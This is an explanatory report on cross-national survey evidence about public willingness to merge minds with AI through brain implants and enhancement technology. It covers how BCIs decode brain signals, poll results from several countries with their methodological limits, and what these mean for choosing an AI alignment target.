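# Would people merge their minds with AI? Survey evidence across countries and what it means for AI alignment

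## What merging with AI means and how surveys ask about it

Cognitive merger means joining a person's thinking to an AI system so closely that the two work as one. The link could be a brain implant, a device worn on the head, or software that someone consults all day. People in Silicon Valley call it "the Merge". Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, explains the term as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Pollsters and academics in many countries have asked the public about parts of this idea, such as brain chips and technology that raises intelligence. The results matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because people who disagree about merger also disagree about what such systems should do for them.

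### From chatbots to uploaded minds

"Merging with AI" can mean several different things, and a person could accept one and reject another. The mildest is constantly using an AI assistant to help with writing, remembering and deciding, with no hardware attached to the body. Some philosophers would count even this as a kind of merging, because they think a notebook that a person always relies on is already part of that person's mind.

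Wearable sensors, which pick up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, are a step closer to merging. Some look like ordinary consumer goods. Built In's *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI), Explained* describes headphones from the start-up Neurable, whose chief executive hopes people will one day use such devices as casually as smartphones. Sensors outside the skull require no surgery but get a weaker, less precise signal, as China Economic Net's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026) explains.

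An implanted brain-computer interface (BCI) puts electrodes on or in the brain and uses AI software to turn brain signals into commands. Consumer researchers call the same hardware an insideable when it is implanted in a healthy person to extend abilities rather than treat an illness. Mind uploading, the most speculative form of merging, would copy a whole mind into a computer, which nobody knows how to do.

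Survey respondents who read the word "implant" may well also think of an older device, such as a pacemaker or cochlear implant, and answer with that in mind. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, have restored hearing in hundreds of thousands of patients, according to *Wired for the future*, a Centre for Future Generations policy paper on European neurotechnology.

### How an implant turns brain signals into movement and words

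Noland Arbaugh, the subject of Vance's profile, lost the use of his arms and legs in a swimming accident in 2016. His brain still produces the signals for movement, but they no longer reach his muscles. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement. UCLH (2025), the London hospital trust behind the British trial, told volunteers that each Neuralink implant has 128 threads with 8 electrodes per thread, which makes 1,024 recording points.

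Nerve cells communicate in brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer, where software counts the spikes in each short window of time. The software must then be calibrated to link these counts to movements. In the calibration session Signals Blog describes, the user imagines moving a hand left, right, up and down to push a cursor across a screen, and the software learns which patterns go with which intended movement.

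The simplest decoders do this by fitting a linear model. Call the list of spike counts x and the cursor's velocity v. During calibration, the software has a rough estimate of the v the user intended, so it can find the table of weights W that brings Wx as close to v as possible. After that, it multiplies each new x by W to get the cursor's new velocity, many times a second. Newer decoders replace W with a neural network. This is the first step that involves AI, which here translates spike counts into cursor movement.

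NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports on Casey Harrell, who used a brain implant to speak at home in a University of California, Davis trial. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. Electrodes across his motor cortex detect signals when he tries to talk. The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* reports that software decodes these signals into phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, and that Harrell can correct the result with an eye tracker before the computer plays it in a copy of his old voice.

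Speech systems of this kind commonly use a language model to turn phonemes into words. The signals are noisy and fit several sentences, so a standard method scores each candidate sentence w by multiplying two probabilities: P(signals | w), how well the recorded activity fits that sentence, and P(w), how likely the sentence is in ordinary language. P(w) is estimated from other people's text, not from the user's brain activity. It hardly matters when the signals are clear, but when they are poor it can decide the outcome and shift the sentence towards what people usually say. In this small but real way, the person and the AI system compose the sentence together, though Harrell keeps the final decision because he can correct the text.

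These systems are still slow compared with ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an implant that lets users type about 22 words a minute. One specialist ranked it among the fastest of its type.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Researchers began recording from single electrodes in monkeys' brains in the 1960s, and in 2006 the American consortium BrainGate reported that people with paralysis could move a cursor using a brain implant. A review of every trial from 1998 to the end of 2023 found only 67 volunteers, according to The Executive Brief. In *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (2026), Mariska Vansteensel, a BCI researcher in Utrecht, estimated that around 150 people had implants by June 2026.

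That estimate already looks low. In November Hong Bo, chief scientist at Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, said that about 120 people in China alone had an implant that had been in place for more than a month (澎湃新闻, *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年*, 2026). The two counts probably differ in definition as well as date, so they shouldn't be added together. A world total in the low hundreds is a fair guess.

Nearly all of these people are paralysed or have lost their speech. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January (Santhosh, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*) and more than 30 by November. Seven of its participants are in Britain, all with conditions that make it hard or impossible to work a computer or phone by hand (UCLH BRC, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for quadriplegia and severe speech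 impairment, with a trial for vision loss to come. In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

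In March, China's regulator approved NEO, an implant from the company Neuracle that works with an air-powered glove to help people with spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp objects. It was the first approval of such a device for commercial use anywhere, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. Surgeons had carried out 14 commercial implantations by 5 December, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. The same report estimates that at least several hundred thousand people in China use non-invasive devices, far more than have implants.

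Implants for healthy people remain a proposal. The trials and the approval above are for patients, and an industry report summarised by China Economic Net describes non-medical uses as being at an early stage. Neuralink states a longer-term aim beyond medicine, to "unlock human potential tomorrow". Minmin Luo, who directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, argues that companies must show an implant can do things that voice commands and eye tracking cannot. That is hard to show for patients and much harder for people who can use their hands. It is also unclear how long implants will keep working. In some people with ALS, an implant helped at first and later stopped working, and researchers do not know why.

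Survey respondents who say yes or no to a brain chip for enhancement are judging a product that nobody can buy and whose risks nobody has measured. Their answers depend heavily on what the question leads them to imagine.

### Why some people want merger and others fear it

Advocates of merging are responding to the prospect that AI will surpass humans. Musk has long argued that people take in information quickly but put it out slowly, through speech or typing with their thumbs, and that a direct link to the brain would let them keep pace with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay "The Merge" that two species competing for dominance would end up in conflict, that merging with the machines was probably the best outcome available, and that phones and social media feeds had already begun the process. He thought a merger could involve electrodes or a close friendship with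 a chatbot. According to the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI has since agreed to help fund Merge Labs, a BCI start-up with an expected valuation of $850 million.

Critics of merging worry mainly about loss of control. A person who does half their thinking through an AI system cannot easily check independently whether it is steering them, and the company that runs it would hold their most private data. Critics add that if the machine half is far faster than the human half, the human may end up contributing very little, and merging would not achieve what its advocates want. Musk's argument about speed may be right about future devices, but present ones don't support it because they are slower than talking.

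### Four questions that surveys run together

"Do you support brain chips?" sounds like a single question. It could be asking any of four.

A survey may ask whether respondents would use the technology themselves, which researchers call willingness. It may also ask about moral acceptability, meaning whether it is right or wrong for anyone to use the technology, or about policy preference, meaning what governments should allow, regulate, fund or ban. Some polls ask whether the technology would be good or bad for society.

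The same person can answer these questions differently for sensible reasons. Someone afraid of surgery may refuse an implant but still think adults should be free to have one. A parent may expect memory implants to make society worse but still buy one for their child because the child's classmates have them. The second case matters most for interpreting polls, because when people reason like this parent, high willingness reflects pressure to keep up and is weak evidence that they welcome the change.

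One German study asked two of these questions separately. Sattler and Pietralla asked a representative sample of adults about brain stimulation devices, which send current into the brain. They found that 25.5% considered using the devices morally acceptable and 28.7% were willing to use them. These figures come from a summary in *Understanding societal challenges* (Schulz, Lillo-Navarro and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a survey in nine European countries, which also reports similar results for BCIs. Although the two percentages are close, the questions are not interchangeable, because the people who find the devices acceptable may not be the same people who are willing to use them.

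Answers also depend on what the device is for and whether it goes inside the body. The German respondents accepted devices for treatment more readily than for self-enhancement, and preferred ones that stay outside the body. An earlier study that Schulz and colleagues cite found that fewer than half of patients with spinal cord injuries accepted invasive technology, even though they have the most to gain from it.

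### Samples and vignettes

Survey results depend on how researchers find respondents as well as on what they ask. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance when the pollster draws addresses at random from a national register. Researchers can then calculate how much the results are likely to vary by chance. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. For the difference between two countries with 1,000 respondents each, it is a little over 4 points, so a 3-point gap between, say, Spain and Hungary may be due to chance.

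Most online polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster then weights the results so that age, sex, region and perhaps education match the census. Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes, and people who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, a difference that matters for a question about brain chips. The problem is worse in comparisons between countries. A panel can come close to the general public where almost everyone is online, but in countries where many people are not, it leans towards the young, urban and educated, which can make the country look more enthusiastic about technology than it is.

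A vignette experiment tests how the details of a scenario change people's answers. The researcher writes a short scenario in several versions and gives each respondent one or more at random. One version might describe an implant that restores memory after a stroke, and another might describe the same implant in a healthy student before an exam. Because chance decides who reads which version, the groups are alike on average, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the changed detail. If the purpose, the surgery and the price each take two forms, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and the researcher can estimate the effect of each detail separately. These experiments are a poor guide to how many people in a country would say yes unless the sample also represents that country's population.

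### The alignment target, and a missing survey

The alignment target of an AI system is the set of preferences, values or principles that its developers build it to serve. Public acceptance of merging with AI matters when choosing that target. An assistant that millions of people consult can encourage them to hand over more of their remembering and deciding, or to keep doing these things themselves. Which of the two serves people well depends on what they want and on whose wants should count, a question on which theories differ. If most people in one country would welcome a closer bond with AI and most in another would not, a single setting would serve one country badly. Merger also makes the target harder to define, because a target assumes that people have wishes apart from the system. The more a system helps to form a person's thoughts, the harder it becomes to tell which wishes were there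 first.

No survey covering several countries appears to have asked people directly whether they would merge with an AI system. The questions so far, including those in YouGov's 17-market poll, have been narrower. In 2024, Schulz and colleagues planned to measure people's needs for neurotechnology, their interest in it, access to it, knowledge of it, trust in it and views on regulating it, and wrote that they knew of no earlier cross-national study of these topics. Their questionnaire would not show whether people want to merge with AI either, because it covers neurotechnologies in general, among which they include cochlear implants, mobile apps and virtual reality games. A respondent could favour all of those without wanting any part of their thinking joined to a machine.

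## Multi-country polls on brain chips, augmentation and intelligence

Multi-country polls have produced very different results, probably in large part because they asked different questions. In 2019, 55% of people across 11 countries supported technology to make people more intelligent, while in 2024, 20% of people across 17 markets said they would consider having a brain chip. The questions probably also account for a good part of each country's place in the rankings. A few national differences appear regardless of who runs the poll or how the question is worded.

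### Would you have a chip in your brain?

In February 2024, the polling company YouGov (2024) asked adults in 17 markets whether they would consider having a computer chip implanted in their brain if the technology went on sale. Overall, 20% said they would. Indians were the most willing at 38%, followed by people in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates at 35% each. Italy and Poland had the highest figures in Europe, at 20% each, and the United States and Britain had the lowest of all, at 11% each. Refusal was highest in Britain (79%), followed by Germany (77%), the United States (76%), and Canada and Spain (75% each). In Hong Kong and Singapore, the most reluctant markets in Asia, 65% said no. Danes were the most likely to be unsure, at 16%.

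The question doesn't specify what the chip is for, so one respondent may have pictured a paralysed man moving a cursor and another a healthy worker trying to think faster. The timing may also have affected the answers. Neuralink had announced its first human implant only weeks before, and many respondents probably had the company and Musk in mind. It is unclear how much their opinion of him affected their answers. People who would "consider" an operation may still decline it, so 20% probably overstates how many would have gone through with one.

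YouGov ran the poll online, with between 500 and 2,002 people in each market. Even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points around a figure of 20%, so small gaps between countries may be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the Indian and Mexican samples represent only city dwellers, and the Indonesian and Hong Kong samples represent only people who are online. The poll therefore missed a large part of the population in India and Indonesia, two of the three most willing markets.

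As a rough estimate, if a third of Indians live in cities and rural Indians are only half as willing as urban ones (19% rather than 38%), the national figure would be about 25% (38 × 1/3 + 19 × 2/3). That is still more than twice the American figure, but much closer to Italy's.

### Is it acceptable to augment the body?

In July 2020 the research firm Opinium surveyed 14,500 adults in 15 European countries and Morocco for the cybersecurity company Kaspersky. The survey was about human augmentation, meaning any technology added to the body to improve it. Kaspersky's *The Future of Human Augmentation 2020* (2020) reports that people in Portugal and Spain were the most likely to find it acceptable (60% each), followed by those in Morocco (53%), Italy (50%), Greece (48%), Romania (46%), Hungary (44%), Belgium (41%), Denmark (40%), Germany (39%), Austria, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands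 (37% each), Switzerland (36%), France (32%) and the United Kingdom (25%).

For its other questions, Kaspersky published only some of the national figures. Overall, 63% would consider augmenting their own bodies, permanently or temporarily. Italians were the most willing, at 81%, ahead of Hungarians (76%) and Moroccans (75%), and Britons were the least willing, at 33%. Across all countries, 39% expected augmentation to be dangerous for society, rising to 53% in France and 52% in both Britain and Italy. The share who wanted governments to regulate it was 47% overall, 77% in Britain, 72% in Italy and 17% in Greece.

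More people would consider augmenting themselves than find augmentation acceptable. The 16 acceptability figures average 43%, which is 20 points below the share who would consider it, and in Italy the difference is 31 points. Many people probably gave a middling answer about acceptability, since it is unlikely that so many would do something they think is wrong. In Spain, 60% found augmentation acceptable, 9% were against it, and the other 31% were in between or unsure. A low place in the ranking can therefore reflect indecision as well as disapproval. Opposition was more common in Britain than in Spain, at about a third of people (the company gives 34% in one place and 36% in another).

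Italians and Britons were equally likely to think augmentation dangerous for society, and large majorities in both countries wanted it regulated. Yet Italians were more than twice as likely to consider augmentation for themselves, so fear of its effects on society can't be the main reason Britons are more reluctant.

Few respondents seem to have been thinking about improving their minds. Given a list of things to improve, 40% chose overall physical health, 33% chose eyesight, and 22% of men and 23% of women chose intelligence or brainpower. Kaspersky's examples of augmentation that people already accept are glasses, hearing aids and pacemakers, which have little to do with thinking.

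Kaspersky, which sells protection against hackers, also had a commercial interest in the results. In its report, the company argues that augmented bodies will need robust security and gives prominence to the 88% of respondents who worried about criminals getting into their devices. Nearly as many worried about devices malfunctioning (86%) or permanently damaging the body (85%), so people seem to have been nervous about the devices in general. Kaspersky's interest is more of a reason to doubt the hacking figure than the ranking of countries, since the sponsor was the same in all 16. However, Kaspersky did not publish the full wording of the questions or explain how Opinium recruited people, which weakens the ranking.

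A second firm, Atomik Research, found a similar ranking of countries when it surveyed 6,500 adults online in seven European countries in March 2021 for the same sponsor. Kaspersky's *Rage against the machines* (2021) reports that 46.5% thought people should be free to enhance their own bodies. Agreement that people should do as they choose was highest in Portugal (56%) and Spain (51%) and lowest in Britain (36%). When asked about people who choose to augment themselves, 30% of Britons called it "weird", compared with 8% of the Portuguese.

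Respondents in 2021 also understood "augmentation" loosely. In that survey, 51% said they had met someone with an augmentation. Very few Europeans have a chip under the skin, so these respondents must have been counting artificial limbs and other medical devices.

### Technology to make people more intelligent

The most carefully documented of these polls came from SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies. *Public views of human enhancement technologies in 11 EU and non-EU countries* (Prudhomme, Nagel and colleagues, 2019) describes a telephone survey that the research company Kantar carried out in March and April 2019. Kantar interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 11 countries, seven in the EU plus Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. It generated landline and mobile numbers at random, so people without internet access could take part. The researchers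 had planned to include China, but a new law there required government consent for social surveys, so they surveyed South Korea instead.

Interviewers first defined human enhancement technology as any drug or technology that takes a healthy person's abilities "beyond normal levels". They then asked each respondent about two of four technologies, picked at random. The most relevant here was "technology to make people more intelligent", which respondents could strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose or strongly oppose. Interviewers didn't say whether this would be a pill, an implant or an AI system, what it would cost or what could go wrong.

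On average across the 11 countries, 55% supported the technology and 43% opposed it, with 18% strongly in favour and 20% strongly against. Support for the other three technologies was similar, at 56% for improving people's moral values, 52% for letting people choose an emotion and 47% for living to 120.

The table gives the national results in per cent. Its last three columns cover follow-up questions about reversibility, babies and employers.

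| Country | Support intelligence technology | Oppose it | Opponents who would support it if reversible | Would let parents enhance a healthy baby | Would let some employers require enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 75 | 24 | 21 | 55 | 69 |
| Poland | 68 | 28 | 35 | 40 | 44 |
| South Africa | 68 | 30 | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| Spain | 62 | 36 | 27 | 39 | 42 |
| Greece | 61 | 36 | 31 | 36 | 68 |
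| South Korea | 59 | 40 | 28 | 55 | 66 |
| Sweden | 48 | 48 | 19 | 15 | 37 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 21 | 27 | 31 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 56 | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| Germany | 36 | 63 | 22 | 17 | 34 |
| France | 35 | 61 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| Average | 55 | 43 | 26 | 36 | 48 |

Only about 500 people per country answered the intelligence question, and in some countries weighting makes the estimates less precise than that sample size suggests. In South Korea, 76% of the people Kantar interviewed had a degree, compared with 36% of the population. Kantar corrected for this by giving non-graduates more weight, so a fairly small group of people determines much of the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance of an estimate. South Korea's was 3.63, so its 522 answers carry about as much information as 522 / 3.63 = 144 answers from a simple random sample. The margin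 of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 144), or about 8 percentage points. In Germany, where the design effect was 1.29, it is about 5 points.

Given these margins of error, the order of Poland, South Africa, Spain, Greece and South Korea means little, but the 40-point gap between Brazil and France is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Refusals are harder to correct for. Response rates ranged from 2% in Brazil, Germany and the United States to 8% in Sweden, and Prudhomme and colleagues concede that people interested in the topics may have been more willing to stay on the line. Random dialling gave almost every adult a chance of selection, but because so few took part, its advantage over a good opt-in panel is smaller than that suggests.

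#### If it could be undone

Kantar's interviewers asked opponents of such technology whether they would support it if its effects were reversible. Most (71%) would still oppose it, while 26% changed their minds, which suggests that fear of being stuck with it isn't the main reason for their opposition. Supporters were almost evenly split, with 49% wanting the technology to be reversible and 47% wanting it to be permanent. Most Dutch supporters (66%) wanted it to be reversible, while most supporters in South Africa (64%), Brazil (63%) and Spain (58%) wanted it to be permanent.

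Still, the opponents who would switch sides would matter in a close vote. Opponents were 43% of all respondents, so if 26% of them switched, average support would rise by about 11 points, from 55% to 66%. Support would rise from 36% to about 50% in Germany and from 35% to about 45% in France.

South Africa stands out because 60% of its opponents changed their minds. This could reflect openness, or it could reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. South Africans had the highest levels of agreement with all three of the survey's agree-or-disagree statements, including 85% for helping low-paid people to afford enhancement, and they usually agreed emphatically. The survey cannot distinguish enthusiasm from politeness, so South Africa's figures deserve more caution than Brazil's.

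#### Babies and employers

Respondents were much less supportive of enhancing someone who cannot consent. Interviewers asked everyone whether "parents should be allowed to enhance certain features of their healthy baby", giving intelligence and strength as examples. Only 36% agreed, while 62% disagreed, including 42% of all respondents who disagreed strongly. The difference was sharpest in Sweden, where 48% supported intelligence technology in general but only 15% supported using it or anything similar on babies. Half of the Swedes who supported the technology would have opened it to all adults but not to children, a larger share than in any other country. They seem to object to parents choosing for a child, since many accept adults choosing for themselves.

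Respondents split almost evenly on whether employers in fields such as the military, medicine and policing should be able to require new staff to have enhancements, with 48% agreeing and 50% disagreeing. Agreement reached 68% in Greece, where only 36% would let parents enhance a baby, and 66% in South Korea. In both countries, 29% of the people who supported intelligence technology would have restricted it to adults whose work it helped, the highest share in the survey. Greeks and South Koreans seem readier than others to see enhancement as professional equipment. Poland ranked joint second in support for intelligence technology, but only 44% of respondents there agreed that employers should be able to require enhancements.

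In most countries, graduates felt more positive about human enhancement as a whole than people without a degree. But graduates were less likely to say that parents should be allowed to enhance a baby (27% against 40%) or that employers should be allowed to demand enhancement (36% against 53%). A pollster who asked only one of these questions would get the wrong idea of which social groups favour enhancement.

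#### Five minutes on the phone

In a foreword he later added to the report, Philip Brey, who coordinated SIENNA, warned readers not to make too much of the results or treat them as answers to policy questions. The call also covered AI and human genomics, and interviewers sometimes had five minutes or less for one of the three subjects. Brey thought respondents might not have had time to reflect.

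The survey's method is another reason to interpret the results with care. People interviewed by phone had to answer immediately, and interviewers never read out "don't know" as an option, so some respondents probably picked a side just to give an answer. Kantar had tested the questions beforehand on ten people each in the Netherlands, Poland and South Africa, found some too complex and simplified them. Prudhomme and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed detail from the questions. The survey therefore measured first reactions to a short phrase. These can differ between countries for good reasons, but they are likely to be less stable than considered views.

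### Memory pills, brain enhancement and edited genes

Three other surveys asked about more specific ways of improving the mind or framed the question differently. The oldest is the European Social Survey, an academic survey of random samples across Europe, which asked about memory-improving medicines in 2004. On average across ten countries, 53% approved of healthy people using such medicines and 23% disapproved (Bard, Gaskell and colleagues, 2018, *Bottom Up Ethics*).

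Switzerland, which was not one of the ten countries, leaned the other way. FORS's *European Social Survey in Switzerland* (2019), a catalogue entry from the Swiss social science data archive, gives the French wording of the question, which asks how justified it is for an otherwise healthy person to take medicines to improve their memory. Of 2,141 Swiss respondents, 678 (32%) called it justified and 960 (45%) unjustified. FORS warns that these are raw counts, not estimates for the Swiss population, but weighting would have to change them a great deal to bring them near the ten-country average. Europeans therefore already disagreed about using medicines for cognitive enhancement 20 years before Neuralink's first patient.

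Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, has asked about the brain more directly but also more vaguely. In early 2010, interviewers asked whether each technology on a list would have a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on "our way of life" over the next 20 years. One item was "brain and cognitive enhancement". In *Biotechnology* (2010), Eurobarometer reported that 59% expected it to have a positive effect and 20% had no opinion.

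The Commission repeated the question in 2021 and again in autumn 2024, when interviewers spoke to 34,207 people in the EU and eight other European countries. In 2024, 73% of EU citizens expected a positive effect, two points more than in 2021, according to Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025). Among member states, the share was highest in Spain (88%), Portugal (87%) and Finland (86%), and lowest in Austria (61%) and Romania (51%).

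The rise since 2010 is less impressive than it looks. The EU had 27 members in both 2010 and 2024, but Croatia joined and Britain left in between. People may also have become more willing to give an opinion. In 2010, 20% gave none, and the positive share among the rest was already 74% (59 / 80).

Some national changes are too abrupt to take at face value. In Sweden, the positive share rose from 38% in 2021 to 70% in 2024. The pollsters had moved Swedish interviews online during the pandemic and changed method again by 2024, so opinion there may have shifted much less than this. Eurobarometer advises caution about such comparisons. The change of method can't explain everything, though, because the positive share fell by 10 points in Britain with the same kind of switch, and rose by 15 points in Greece and 14 in Poland without one.

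In 2024, 55% of EU citizens expected AI to have a positive effect, six points fewer than in 2021 and the lowest figure for any technology on the list. Europeans were much more positive about enhancing the brain than about AI. Cognitive merger would combine the two, and neither figure shows how Europeans would view the combination.

People view gene editing least favourably of all. Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020) covers 20 publics across Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and the Americas, surveyed mostly by telephone between October 2019 and March 2020. A median of 63% across the 20 publics called gene-editing research a misuse of technology. Indians were the most favourable, with 56% calling it appropriate, according to Courthouse News.

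Support for editing a baby's genes depended on the purpose. A median of 70% thought it appropriate for treating serious illness, and 14% for making the baby more intelligent. *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies*, a critique by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, objects to how Pew worded its questions. But the group accepts that opposition to editing for intelligence was strong, and cites the 82% who called it a misuse of technology.

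Only months earlier, 36% of people in Kantar's poll agreed that parents should be allowed to enhance a baby's intelligence or strength, more than double Pew's 14%. The polls covered different countries, so wording is not the whole explanation. But Kantar's question did not mention genes. Kantar also asked what parents should be allowed to do, while Pew asked whether the Pew example was an appropriate use of technology or a misuse, and many people would permit things they would not call appropriate.

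### How Spain goes from first place to near the bottom

Spaniards' answers varied widely with the question. In the 2020 poll of 16 countries, 60% of Spaniards found augmentation acceptable, tied for the highest share. But when YouGov asked about a brain chip, 75% of Spaniards said they would not consider one, about the same as the 76% of Americans.

The other 25% were willing or unsure. At most 20% of people were willing in any European market, and at most 16% were unsure in any market, so between 9% and 20% of Spaniards must have been willing.

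The change is starker for Spain and Britain, which were 35 points apart on whether augmentation is acceptable but 4 points apart on refusing a chip. Chance alone could produce a gap of 5 points between two random samples of 500 people, the smallest size used in the chip poll. Someone who read only the first poll would conclude that Spaniards and Britons hold very different views about merging with machines, but the second found hardly any difference.

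The two polls differed in several ways. Kaspersky asked whether augmenting the body was acceptable for people in general, while YouGov asked whether respondents would have a chip put in their own brains. The polls were nearly four years apart, and Neuralink put an implant into its first human patient during that time. The pollsters also drew respondents from different pools of people.

Other results make some of these explanations unlikely. Seven months after the chip poll, Spaniards were the most hopeful people in the EU about brain and cognitive enhancement, so they had not turned against the whole idea by 2024 and can't be completely opposed to technology that affects the brain.

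In Italy, 81% of respondents would consider augmenting their bodies, but only 20% would consider a brain chip. In Britain, the figures were 33% and 11%, so the gap between the two countries was 48 points for augmentation and 9 for brain chips. Both pollsters asked Italians what they would consider for themselves, so Italy's drop can't be explained by people approving of things for others that they would refuse for themselves. Differences between the samples might account for a few points of the 61-point drop, but hardly for all of it.

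The most likely remaining reason is the chip itself. When the question is a vague one about augmentation, people can picture something they would like, such as perfect eyesight or a good memory in old age, but a question about a brain chip makes them think of surgery, and perhaps of a company with access to their heads. Countries that differ a lot in their views on augmentation in general may differ much less about having a chip implanted.

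Other countries' rankings also change between polls. Britain came last of 16 countries on augmentation, but its 73% on brain and cognitive enhancement equals the EU average. Romania came sixth of the same 16 on augmentation but last of the EU's 27 members on brain enhancement. A country ranking based on a single poll partly reflects how people reacted to its wording.

### Where the polls agree

Men are keener than women almost everywhere. The gap was 10 points on brain chips (25% of men against 15% of women), 10 points on whether augmentation is acceptable (48% against 38%) and 7 points on letting parents enhance a baby (40% against 33%). The pollsters asked different questions, some online and one by telephone, so the gap is unlikely to come from any one questionnaire.

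Some national patterns also hold across different questions. Germans and the French ranked lowest on intelligence technology, the French were second from last on augmentation, and Germans were among the firmest in refusing a chip. Britons were the most reluctant in both augmentation polls and in the chip poll, although their average score on brain enhancement doesn't fit this pattern. Indians were the most willing to consider a chip and the most favourable to gene-editing research. Brazilians gave the highest support to all four technologies in the SIENNA survey, and Moroccans were near the top on augmentation. YouGov's urban and online samples can't explain all of the enthusiasm in these three countries, since two of them were not in the chip poll's list of leaders. Measuring how much people differ within each country would require individual answers.

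Two pollsters, asking different questions a year apart, also found Greeks reluctant to leave augmentation to the state. Only 17% of Greeks wanted governments to regulate it, the lowest figure in the 2020 poll. Prudhomme and colleagues reported that 48% of Greeks thought scientists should be most responsible for the safety of enhancement technology, while 15% chose the government. Among Germans, 29% chose scientists and 24% chose the government.

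People in these surveys also prefer treatment to enhancement. Pew's respondents would edit a baby's genes to cure a disease but not to raise its intelligence. The Europeans and Moroccans in the augmentation poll were more comfortable with existing devices, such as pacemakers, than with future ones. The German study of brain stimulation devices also found a preference for treatment over enhancement.

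The published results show no country where a majority wants the chip. The highest figure is India's 38%, which covers only people in cities and counts everyone who would consider it.

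## Academic questionnaires that compare countries

Polls show how many people would refuse a brain chip, but rarely why. To find the reasons, academic researchers have asked smaller groups in a few countries dozens of questions. People in these studies worry more about hacking, surgery and broken devices than about losing their sense of self, and their attitudes depend less on their country than the polls suggest. Most respondents were students or members of online panels, so the results are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common an attitude is.

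### Fear for the self and fear of what could go wrong

The most detailed comparison covers Canada, Germany and Spain. In *Do Publics Share Experts’ Concerns about Brain–Computer Interfaces?*, Sample, Sattler and colleagues (2019) examined whether ordinary people share the worries about BCIs that are common in the academic literature. They took the main worries from a review of 42 articles and settled on 26 after consulting experts and testing drafts. Members of a commercial online panel read a short briefing, with pictures of a worn device and an implanted one, and rated each worry from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (extremely concerning).

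Nearly 5,000 people started the questionnaire, but the results include only 1,403 of them. Most of the others failed an attention check. Excluding them removed careless answers but also left a sample of unusually patient panel members.

New forms of hacking had the highest average (8.1), followed by serious device failure (7.9) and unintended side effects (7.6). Becoming cyborgs (5.7) and unfair enhancement (5.5) were near the bottom.

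The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions that the same people tend to rate high or low together, and found two sets of worries. The worries they call agent-related are about what a BCI does to its user as a person: becoming a cyborg, redefining humanity, changing the self, doubting one's authenticity, defining what is normal and enabling unfair enhancement. Those they call consequence-related are hacking, limited availability, surgical complications, device failure and media hype. The published scores average 5.9 for the six agent-related worries and 7.4 for the five consequence-related ones.

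If these ratings reflect what puts people off, better engineering could make many of them willing to use a BCI. A secure, reliable device that needed no surgery would address most of the worries about consequences, but it would not reassure someone who thinks a BCI would make them a different person. Sample and colleagues did not ask whether respondents would use a BCI themselves, so the link between these ratings and willingness is a guess.

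Some of the worries most relevant to cognitive merger were in neither group: access to private data (rated 7.2), unclear responsibility (7.2) and reduced autonomy (6.8). The comparison of countries covers only the two groups, so it doesn't show whether, for example, Germans fear losing control more than Spaniards do.

Respondents also rated their enthusiasm and worry about BCIs in six areas of life, again from 1 to 10.

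| Area of life | Enthusiasm | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and assistive technology | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Education and learning | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Entertainment and recreation | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Work | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Military, police and security | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Marketing and commerce | 4.1 | 6.3 |

The score for education is surprising because education is the area closest to cognitive enhancement, and people elsewhere tend to resist enhancing healthy people. But the question covered wearable devices as well as implants, and someone who would welcome a headset that helps pupils concentrate may still refuse surgery to learn faster.

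### Who worries more

Sample and colleagues used regression to separate the effect of country from those of gender, age, education, religiosity, disability and knowledge of BCIs. Women and more religious people were more concerned about both the self and consequences. Older and less educated people were more concerned only about consequences.

Respondents in the three countries did not differ significantly from one another in their worries about the self. Spaniards were more concerned about consequences than Canadians (p = 0.001) and Germans (p < 0.001) were, while Canadians and Germans did not differ on this.

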